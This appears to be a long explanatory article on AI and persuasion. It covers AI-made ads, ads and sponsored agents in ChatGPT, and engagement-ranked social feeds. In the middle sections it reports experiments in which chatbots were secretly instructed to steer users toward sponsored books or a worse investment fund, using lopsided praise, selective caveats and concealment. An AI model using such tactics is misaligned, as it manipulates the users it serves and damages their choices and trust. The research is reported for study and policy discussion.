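Researchers at New York University and Emory University found a clearer advantage for AI. They compared display ads made by human experts, the same ads after AI edited them, and ads that AI created from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-made ads raised click-through rates by up to 19%, while AI editing brought no significant improvement.

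The live test promoted beauty products on Google's display network, which places banner ads on websites and apps. *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a post by Dataïads, which sells AI advertising tools, reports click-through rates of 3.73% for the human ads and 4.44% for the fully AI-made ones. The ten versions were shown 105,999 times in total and received 4,026 clicks, an average of only about 400 per version. AI editing may have failed because people found the edited pictures less realistic.

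In some versions the AI also redesigned the product's packaging, which raised clicks by roughly another 15%. A company could use this result to choose new packaging. If it ran the ad but kept selling the product in the old packaging, the ad would misrepresent the product.

Labels had a larger effect than whether a human or AI designed the ad. Ads labelled as made or edited by AI had a click-through rate of 2.56%, which was 31.5% lower than the rate for unlabelled human ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. Compared with unlabelled AI ads, which did better than the human ones, the drop would be about 42%, though that figure is rough because the labelled ads included some that AI had only edited.

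By contrast, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI model or a human policy expert. The two results may be compatible, because people browsing a website can ignore a labelled ad, while people in a survey read the message whatever the label says. A label could therefore reduce attention to an ad without making it less persuasive to those who read it.

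Advertisers have a reason to avoid labeling AI-made ads, but in a survey by the market research company Ipsos, 79% of people said companies should have to disclose their use of AI.

### Where human ads still won

*AI Ads Are Good Enough* (Ipsos, 2026) found that AI-made ads did worse than professionally made ones. Ipsos and Syracuse University showed 3,000 US consumers 20 video ads for ten major brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. Half were 30-second ads by professional teams. For each of these, Google's Gemini worked out a brief that could have led to the ad, then planned a new ad from that brief. OpenAI's Sora 2 generated the video, and nobody edited the result.

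The human ads scored 14% higher on Ipsos' index of short-term sales effects and 17% higher on its index of long-term brand effects. These indices predict sales from viewers' responses, and nobody measured actual purchases. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) adds that the human ads dated from before 2021, to make sure they involved no AI. Some viewers may therefore have seen these ads before, which could have raised the ads' scores.

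INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which AI-generated pictures outperformed a professional designer's. Daviet and Nishimura built a system that learned from live tests which AI-generated backgrounds attracted clicks. Its pictures had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for the designer's and 0.78% for AI pictures chosen only for their looks. Eighteen months later, without retraining, the system's pictures reached 3.38%, while the company's new human-designed campaign reached 3.24%.

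| Source | What AI made | What it competed with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exner and colleagues | Still images | Advertisers' own images | Clicks | No clear difference |
| NYU Stern | Complete display ads | Ads by human experts | Clicks | AI up to 19% higher |
| INFORMS | Backgrounds selected using click data | A designer's pictures | Clicks | AI 51% higher, then 4% higher in the follow-up |
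| Ipsos | 30-second videos | Major brands' ads | Predicted sales | Humans 14% higher |

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the conflict. A still image has to attract a click, while a 30-second ad often has to tell a story. Ipsos found that AI was weakest at storytelling and emotion. The best AI ads in its test presented a problem and a product that solved it, as many ads in feeds do. The AI also worked from a brief based on the human ad, and no person improved the result.

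The evidence suggests that AI can match ordinary human work on simple picture ads and sometimes beat it, especially when the AI learns from results. It doesn't show that AI can replace the best teams on a major brand campaign, though video models newer than Sora 2, which dates from 2025, may have narrowed the gap with those teams.

### From clicks to extra sales

None of these studies measured how many additional purchases the AI ads caused. Exner and colleagues came closest, finding no significant difference in the share of clicks that led to a purchase in campaigns aimed at sales. But the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5% lower odds of a purchase to 46% higher. The estimate also included people who would have bought anyway.

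Meta's Lift tests can exclude those people. Meta randomly assigns some users to a control group and runs the ad auction for them as usual. If the campaign's ad wins, the system removes it and shows the next-best ad. The advertiser compares all purchases in the two groups, whether or not the buyer clicked. The same software selects viewers in both groups, so the viewers should be alike. Burtch and colleagues found that across 3,204 Lift tests, the groups differed no more often than chance would predict.

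A/B tests have no control group that sees no ads, and they count only the purchases that Meta credits to each ad. Suppose Meta credits ad A with 100 purchases, 90 of which would have happened anyway, and ad B with 80 purchases, 40 of which would have happened anyway. Ad A wins the A/B test, even though it caused only 10 extra purchases and ad B caused 40.

A Lift test can include both ads, each with its own control group. It would show which ad adds more sales under normal delivery, though Meta might still show the two ads to different kinds of people.

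The main obstacle is the number of people a test needs. In the earlier shoe shop example, 50 of every 100,000 people who saw the ad bought shoes, and the ad caused 10 of those purchases. If an AI version caused 12 instead, an improvement of a fifth, the shop would have to distinguish 52 purchases per 100,000 people from 50. For the expected gap to be twice the typical chance variation, each ad would have to be shown to about 10 million people. The Lift tests that Burtch and colleagues examined averaged just under 5 million people each, including the control groups. El Fraihi and colleagues' live engagement test reached about 12,700 people.

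## A shopping chatbot that promotes sponsored books

An ad in a feed is separate from the posts around it, so a user can learn to scroll past it. A shopping chatbot both selects and describes products, and a sponsor could pay to influence either step. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much this could change what people choose.

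In January and February 2026, 2,012 US adults who regularly read eBooks each chose an eBook from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it free. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. In the chat versions, the person told a language model what they wanted and the model searched the catalogue. The researchers used five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3. Each search returned five books, one of them sponsored.

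| Condition | How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search | At the top of each results page, without a label | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement only | First in the row of suggestions, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat that persuades | As above, but the model had instructions to steer people towards them | 61.2% |
| The same, with labels | Marked "Sponsored", after a warning that the chatbot would promote some books | 55.5% |
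| The same, with concealment | No label, and the model had instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The five models did not differ significantly in any condition.

### What the instruction to persuade added

The placement-only chat separates the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of a chatbot that tries to sell. People chose sponsored books only 4.4 percentage points more often with this chat than with search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The persuading chat differed only in the model's instructions, and it raised sponsored choices by another 34.4 percentage points. If persuasion turned nobody away from a sponsored book, the models redirected nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one.

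Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate seen with search. That comparison is harder to interpret because the search page had no sales text. They did not test a search page with the same enthusiastic descriptions, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on conversation.

The models promoted the sponsored books partly by saying less in favor of the others. Demonstrably false claims about sponsored books were rare. Suppose someone asks for a novel about the sea. The chatbot writes a warm paragraph about why the sponsored novel suits this reader, describes another only as "a historical novel set on a whaling ship", and warns that a third has a slow start. Each statement may be true, but the reader gets a false impression of how the books compare, which fits the definition of manipulation as misrepresentation.

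People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model gave more caveats about unsponsored books or described them with less enthusiasm. Claims that the sponsored book suited the person also predicted this choice, but less strongly. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to people who were already interested.

### Why hiding the aim made it less persuasive

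When the models had to conceal their aim, they treated the books more evenly:

| How sponsored and other books differed | Persuasion | Persuasion with concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words about the sponsored book | 67 | 29 |
| Claims of a personal fit, more often for sponsored books | 65 pp | 33 pp |
| Caveats, more often for other books | 55 pp | 38 pp |
| Flat descriptions, more often for other books | 42 pp | 8 pp |

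Lopsided treatment helps sell a book, but a careful reader could notice it, so a model that hides its bias also loses some of its persuasive effect. These differences in treatment, together with other features of the wording, statistically account for over 90% of the 20.5 pp drop caused by concealment.

Few people noticed the promotion, even when the models did not conceal it. After shopping, 22.3% of people in the openly persuading chat reported any bias or steering, compared with 14.6% when the persuasion was concealed and about 11% in the two placement conditions. Those who noticed persuasion were usually right about which books were being promoted. In the openly persuading chat, 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues combine noticing the persuasion and correctly naming the books into one accuracy score, which counts anyone who noticed nothing as zero. The score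 was 17.9% for open persuasion and 9.5% for concealed persuasion.

Concealment therefore reduced sponsored choices by a third and kept only about one person in 13 from noticing. A company that cared only about immediate sales would have little reason to use it. Concealment would appeal more to a company worried about complaints, journalists or regulators.

### Labels that people saw and followed anyway

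The "Sponsored" labels and the warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than half of the people who had been warned still chose a sponsored book. The confidence interval runs from a 15.2-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the experiment does not show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the two groups may have differed slightly.

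Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported any bias, although all had received the warning. Some may have missed the labels, and others may have regarded a labelled promotion as ordinary advertising rather than bias. The models wrote much the same text with or without labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

In live campaigns on websites, ads labelled as AI-made got far fewer clicks. The eBook labels disclosed who benefited rather than how the ad was made. The eBook shoppers had also asked for suggestions, and the labelled book was one of the five they received, so it was harder to ignore than a website banner. The label also did not explain why the other four books had such dull descriptions.

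### Were the readers harmed?

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. In the persuading chat 37.6% kept it, compared with 30.3% in the placement-only chat and 33.1% with search, but none of the differences was significant. Participants in all three conditions were also about equally confident in their choice and said they were about as likely to read the book within a month. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction, because people who had merely given in would have taken the dollar.

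This is fair evidence against a large, immediate loss. The sponsored book was also one of five that matched the request, so it was often a reasonable choice. But the test has two weaknesses. Nearly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book, though the books cost $7.40 on average, so many probably cared little which book they got. People with weak preferences are easy to redirect and lose little when it happens. Participants also valued the book just after reading the chatbot's praise for it. Exaggerated praise would have inflated their valuations, and nobody checked later whether they enjoyed the book.

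The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points in the placement-only chat and by a non-significant 1.2 points with search. In the persuading chat, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book, about one in six, switched to the dollar. They had learned how they came to choose the book but nothing new about the book itself. Some may have concluded that the praise was unreliable, while others may have resented being steered.

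The fall was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start. Learning that a model had been trying to influence them apparently affected them more than the labels had.

A chatbot in a real shop could harm customers more than the one in the experiment. Participants got every book for free, so the chatbot could not steer them towards a worse price. The sponsors were also chosen at random, whereas in a real market the seller with the highest profit margin can often pay the most for promotion.

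### A fund that is worse in every market

People's tastes in books differ, so it is hard to prove that someone chose the wrong one. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, the University of Bayreuth economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) avoided this problem by using two investment funds, one of which was certain to pay less.

Each investor received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many to put into a fund. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For an investment of x units per period, the payouts are:

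Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, so it cannot change which one pays more. Fund A is better for anyone investing 66 units or less, and fund B for anyone investing more. The formulas also give the cost of a wrong choice:

| Units invested per period | Better fund | Loss from choosing the other | Loss in money at average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
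| 15 | A | 26% | 9 pence |
| 45 | A | 3.3% | 4 pence |
| 100 | B | 2.2% | 6 pence |

The sums in the experiment were trivial, but 2.2% of a £100,000 retirement fund is £2,200.

Before choosing a fund, some investors chatted with an adviser based on GPT-5 mini that had secret instructions to promote one of the funds, selected at random. Other investors got advice from people who earned £2.50 if the investor picked a particular fund. Among investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund.

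| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could prevent most mistakes or nearly double them, depending on one line of its instructions. It was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, both when it reduced mistakes and when it increased them. The comparison with professionals involved only 200 investors, and the professionals' smaller effect with the worse fund could be due to chance.

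Among people investing 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutrally presented chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that financial literacy may therefore not be enough to protect people. They also note that many of these investors may simply have picked the fund with the lower management fee. That shortcut gives the right answer for large investments but the wrong one for smaller investments, and only 28.1% of people investing less chose correctly without advice. People who rely on a shortcut may be easier to talk out of a good choice than people who have done the calculation.

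Disclosure did no better here than in the bookshop. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but knowing this made no detectable difference. But they did not know which fund earned the bonus, so they could not tell which way to correct for it. A notice such as "the bank earns more if you choose fund A" might have worked better.

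Investors whom the neutrally presented chatbot steered towards the worse fund rated its advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 for those it steered towards the better one. Their satisfaction barely reflected the difference between the funds, which is a reason to be cautious about concluding that the eBook readers were not harmed, since the main evidence for that is their satisfaction with their choice.

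### Ads beside the answer in ChatGPT

In both experiments, the chatbot's advice itself served a hidden interest. OpenAI, the largest company selling ads in a general chatbot, says it does not allow this. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults using the free version or the cheaper Go subscription. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than half a per cent of Meta's advertising revenue.

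Under the policy in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ads do not influence answers, and they are labelled and visually separate from them. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation's topic, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Someone asking about recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but no chats or personal details. Users can turn off personalisation, or avoid ads by paying for a higher tier or accepting fewer free messages.

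OpenAI's rules for the test excluded users it knew or predicted to be under 18, and conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. The company has since described checks that help keep ads out of contexts where users are emotionally vulnerable, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). These checks address cases like the jumper ad aimed at people who feel low.

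*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model also works inside the ad system, interpreting what a user wants over several messages and running the auction. Someone shopping for a chair who has explained their budget, back pain and deadline has supplied far more information than a search query would. OpenAI tells advertisers that they can reach people in the moments that "shape decisions, and lead to purchase".

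Three arrangements are easy to confuse:

| Arrangement | Who the text serves | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Ad beside an answer | The answer serves the user and the ad serves the advertiser | None; placement-only chat is the nearest |
| Promotion inside an answer | The answer partly serves a sponsor | Chat that persuades: 61.2% chose sponsored books |
| Labelled chat with a company's agent | The whole conversation serves the company | None; persuasion with labels is the nearest |

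If OpenAI follows its policy, the 61.2% figure is weak evidence about ads in ChatGPT today. But users would have difficulty checking whether it does, since most people in the eBook experiment missed steering much stronger than a slight bias. An outside auditor could do better by asking ChatGPT the same questions from many accounts, with and without ads, and comparing the answers.

The third arrangement began in September 2026, when OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents with selected US advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser, ask it questions and then follow a link to the advertiser's website. OpenAI says this conversation is "distinct from ChatGPT's independent answers" and separate from the original chat (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*).

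This separation is clearer than a label on one of five suggestions. People enter the conversation deliberately and can expect a company's agent, like a salesperson, to favour its products. But the separation also gives advertisers a live conversation with someone who has already shown interest by clicking. AI has been most persuasive in live conversations, on politics and charity as well as shopping. The 55.5% from the labelled book chat is not a forecast for these agents, because that chatbot compared many publishers' books rather than representing one seller.

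Ordinary ads are becoming more conversational too. OpenAI is introducing a feature that adjusts an ad's wording to the surrounding conversation, according to 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*. An ad that repeats a user's requirements resembles the eBook experiment's claims that a book suited the user, even if the ad stays in a labelled box.

OpenAI's competitors took different positions on ads in early 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that Google was running ads in the AI summaries above its search results but said it had no current plans to put them in its assistant, Gemini, and that Anthropic was advertising its refusal to run any.

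### Chats that influence the feed

Meta can profit from a conversation without showing an ad in it. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's interactions with its AI features to select posts and ads on its apps, starting that December. In Meta's example, a chat about hiking might lead to posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, sexual orientation or political views to select ads.

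A chatbot under this policy could give impartial advice about boots and still make the user a more valuable target for advertisers. A recent statement of what someone wants to buy is probably among the most useful information for targeting ads. Separating answers from ads doesn't address this, because the influence comes later, in a feed where the user may not connect the ad with the chat.

Personal agents such as Meta's Muse could both recommend products and buy them. In the eBook experiment, people at least saw all five books before they chose. Someone who asks an agent to find and buy a pair of boots may see only the pair it picked. A sponsor could influence that choice without persuasive text, and the buyer would see no neglected alternatives that might make them suspicious.

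## Feeds ranked for engagement

A feed can influence people without anyone writing a persuasive message, because its ranking determines which of thousands of existing posts they read. X and Meta rank posts largely by predicted engagement, and more time in the feed gives the companies more ad slots to sell. Researchers have tested the effects of engagement ranking by comparing it with other orderings in real users' feeds.

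### Angrier tweets that few people asked for

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the two timelines that Twitter, now X, offered its users. The engagement-based timeline ordered tweets by how likely the user was to reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage. The chronological timeline showed the newest tweets from accounts the user followed.

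In February 2023 the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each timeline for 806 US users. A browser extension covered the page while it saved the tweets selected by the algorithm, so participants didn't see them before the survey. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

| Rating | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
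| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm's timeline was angrier than a random one from the chronological timeline about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the timelines didn't differ.

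People's choices to follow angry accounts can't explain the extra anger, because the chronological timeline already reflected those choices. People didn't particularly want the extra anger either. Overall, they liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than those in the chronological timeline, and they liked its political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based timeline increased the time people spent on the platform, so longer use was a poor sign that they valued the political tweets.

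The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and rating a tweet carefully is different from scrolling past it. The study measured how people felt right after each tweet, which is weak evidence of their opinions a month later.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same ratings to simulate another timeline, made up of the ten highest-scoring tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. This timeline contained less anger and partisanship and more happiness than the engagement-based one.

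The feed ranked by what users said they wanted also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because people objected more to attacks on their own side than to attacks on their opponents. A feed that gave users what they asked for could therefore be more pleasant and still leave them with a one-sided view of politics.

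When two tweets had the same score, the researchers put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the reader's own side. However, the simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil posts by political opponents.

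### Moving hostile posts down the feed

To test whether hostile posts change how people feel about their opponents, researchers had to change the posts people saw for longer than one sitting. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) describes a way to do this by turning a social science measure into a goal for the ranking software. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, applied the idea to live feeds on X before the 2024 US election.

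The study's browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts were hostile by this measure, and they made up roughly one in ten posts overall.

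After three days with their normal feeds, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down their feeds. In a parallel experiment, others had extra hostile posts added, about 11 a day on average. Both experiments had control groups with unchanged feeds, and 1,256 people completed the study. They rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% interval |
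|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 points | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 points | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be fairly weak, but together they are more convincing because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions. The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between the parties. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

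Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the effect to about three years of growing hostility between US parties. Their final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted longer. Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points on a 100-point scale while people were scrolling, but not in the final survey.

It is less clear whether a less hostile feed reduces engagement. The early version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, says people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. These findings may be consistent, because the differences in the early version were in the same direction. Any drop in engagement was probably small, but the experiment was not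 large enough to measure it well.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues altered X's ranking, so their results do not show how the ordinary ranking affects people's opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in the summer of 2023. They asked 4,965 US users which feed they normally used, then paid them to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. This let them measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

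| Outcome | Turning it on (pp) | Turning it off (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The effects of turning the algorithm on were all statistically significant, but turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The algorithm showed more political posts, especially conservative ones, and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

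The accounts people followed may explain the difference. People who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows the accounts it led them to, so much of its influence may remain.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed respond differently to political posts. Only about a quarter of participants had been using that feed, which they had to select themselves. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out differences in personality.

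The experiment also helps to interpret an earlier one on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other important attitudes.

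This result is good evidence that a chronological feed would not quickly undo any effect Meta's algorithm had already had. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm had no effect, since nobody in the experiment turned it on for the first time. Facebook's chronological feed also contained fewer uncivil posts but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes could have partly cancelled out.

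Turning on X's algorithm did not make people more hostile to the other party either, although it changed their views on particular issues. Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility, perhaps because they moved hostile posts down the feed, which cut the number people saw by over 90%, rather than slightly changing the whole mix of posts.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how people can stay longer on a platform without getting more out of it. A platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but can only observe their behaviour might therefore mistake longer use for greater benefit.

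Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each post, if the impulsive self wants another, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling.

Four quantities determine what happens:

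- v is the average value of a post to the considered self, as long as it is still interested.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self is still interested.
- p is the chance that a post triggers the impulse to continue.

The expected length of a visit, in posts, is:

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first part counts the posts that the considered self wanted, and the second counts those that the user scrolls through afterwards on impulse. Each wanted post brings a net benefit of v − W. Each impulsive one costs W, because the time could have gone to something better. The expected benefit of a visit is therefore:

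benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In an invented example, a post is worth 1.5 and the alternative is worth 1. The platform starts with the feed in the first row and tries some changes.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
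| Even harder to put down | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen a visit from 10 posts to 14. One makes the user better off and the other removes most of the benefit, but a platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. With the last feed, a visit would leave the user worse off than staying away, so the considered self stops opening the app. The platform would see use rise steadily and then suddenly collapse.

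Just before the collapse, at a p of about 0.83, the user reads 15 posts per visit and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only how hard its feed is to put down, the version that maximises use leaves the user with zero benefit.

Posts that are hard to stop reading may also be more enjoyable. If every increase in p in the example also raised the value of a post by the same amount, the user's benefit would grow from 5 to nearly 10, at about 12 posts per visit. It would then fall, reaching zero at about 24 posts. The length of visits would not show when pursuing engagement had stopped helping the user and started harming them.

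The model is deliberately simple and treats the considered self's preferences as the true ones, though people can be too strict with themselves and later be glad they kept scrolling. It shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do.

### Self-control and collective traps

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated the size of the self-control problem in *Digital Addiction*. In a randomised experiment, people who could limit their own future screen time used social media substantially less. They would have had little reason to set limits if their impulses had matched their considered wishes. People who received temporary payments to cut down also kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

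From these results, the economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The exact figure depends on their economic model, but the popularity of the limits is more direct evidence that many people use social media more than they want to.

Even a person with perfect self-control could be worse off because a platform exists. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked US college students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students stayed. But students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

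Researchers usually value a free product by asking how much people would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, both platforms benefited these students. Answers to the second question suggest that some of the $59 was compensation for being left out while everyone else was on TikTok. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a popular platform can lower W by making time away from it less pleasant, and the considered self may then be right to open an app it wishes did not exist. College students are probably more exposed to this pressure than most adults, so the amounts may not apply to other users.

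### Retention and surveys

Platforms reply that they optimise for more than clicks or time spent. They test whether a new ranking keeps people coming back, and Meta also uses predictions of whether people would say in a survey that a post was worth their time.

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, reasoning that people return to a product that makes them feel good.

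Retention gives only limited protection, probably because even a small benefit is a reason to return. In the model's example, the benefit of a visit falls from 5 to 1 without the user leaving. On a real platform, some users would leave earlier than others, which would give the platform a better warning than in the model. But habit and the fear of being left out can keep people coming back when they benefit little, and a retention test would count them as satisfied.

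Survey answers are a better guide because people can say that they regret the time they spent. But most users seldom answer surveys, while a feed receives a behavioural signal from every post someone scrolls past. X lists 15 actions that its software predicted as of May 2026, and none is a survey answer. The closest is tapping "not interested", which directly states a preference and counts against a post. From these taps the platform can learn which posts people disliked most, but little about the ones they valued.

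Still, Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that platforms show people mostly what they dislike. The mismatch between the ranking and users' preferences was in political tweets. A platform might remove much of that mismatch by using surveys mainly to correct its ranking of political posts, without losing what people like about the rest of the feed.

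### Language models as rankers

Language models can now judge a post by its content before anyone has clicked on it, so platforms can rank posts for something other than engagement. X, however, has used the technology behind these models mainly to predict engagement better.

X's ranking model, adapted from Grok-1, learns from sequences of user actions instead of sequences of words. None of its 15 predictions is about whether a post is true or worth reading. X says it has removed every hand-written signal of relevance and most rules of thumb. A separate system classifies posts by subject, detects spam and helps enforce the platform's rules.

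The change also makes the published code less informative. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, points out that earlier versions openly contained special treatment of Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. If a trained model learns a similar preference from its data, that preference will not appear in the code. Outsiders would have to find it by testing the feed, as Gauthier and colleagues did.

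Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used language models for a different purpose. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on the desktop versions of Facebook, Reddit and X. Some kept the normal ranking, and the others received one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
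- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third added posts that contradicted political stereotypes, such as a liberal organisation taking a conservative position.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

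Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points out of 100. Moving outrage down in the feed and adding news had the clearest effects. The researchers found no improvement in well-being or in empathy towards the other side. Even people who received extra news did not score detectably better on a test of news knowledge.

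Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase on X implies that its own ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention. Stray and colleagues conclude that healthier ranking need not conflict with a platform's business. This is a reasonable reading for X, but the experiment did not measure advertising revenue, and the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

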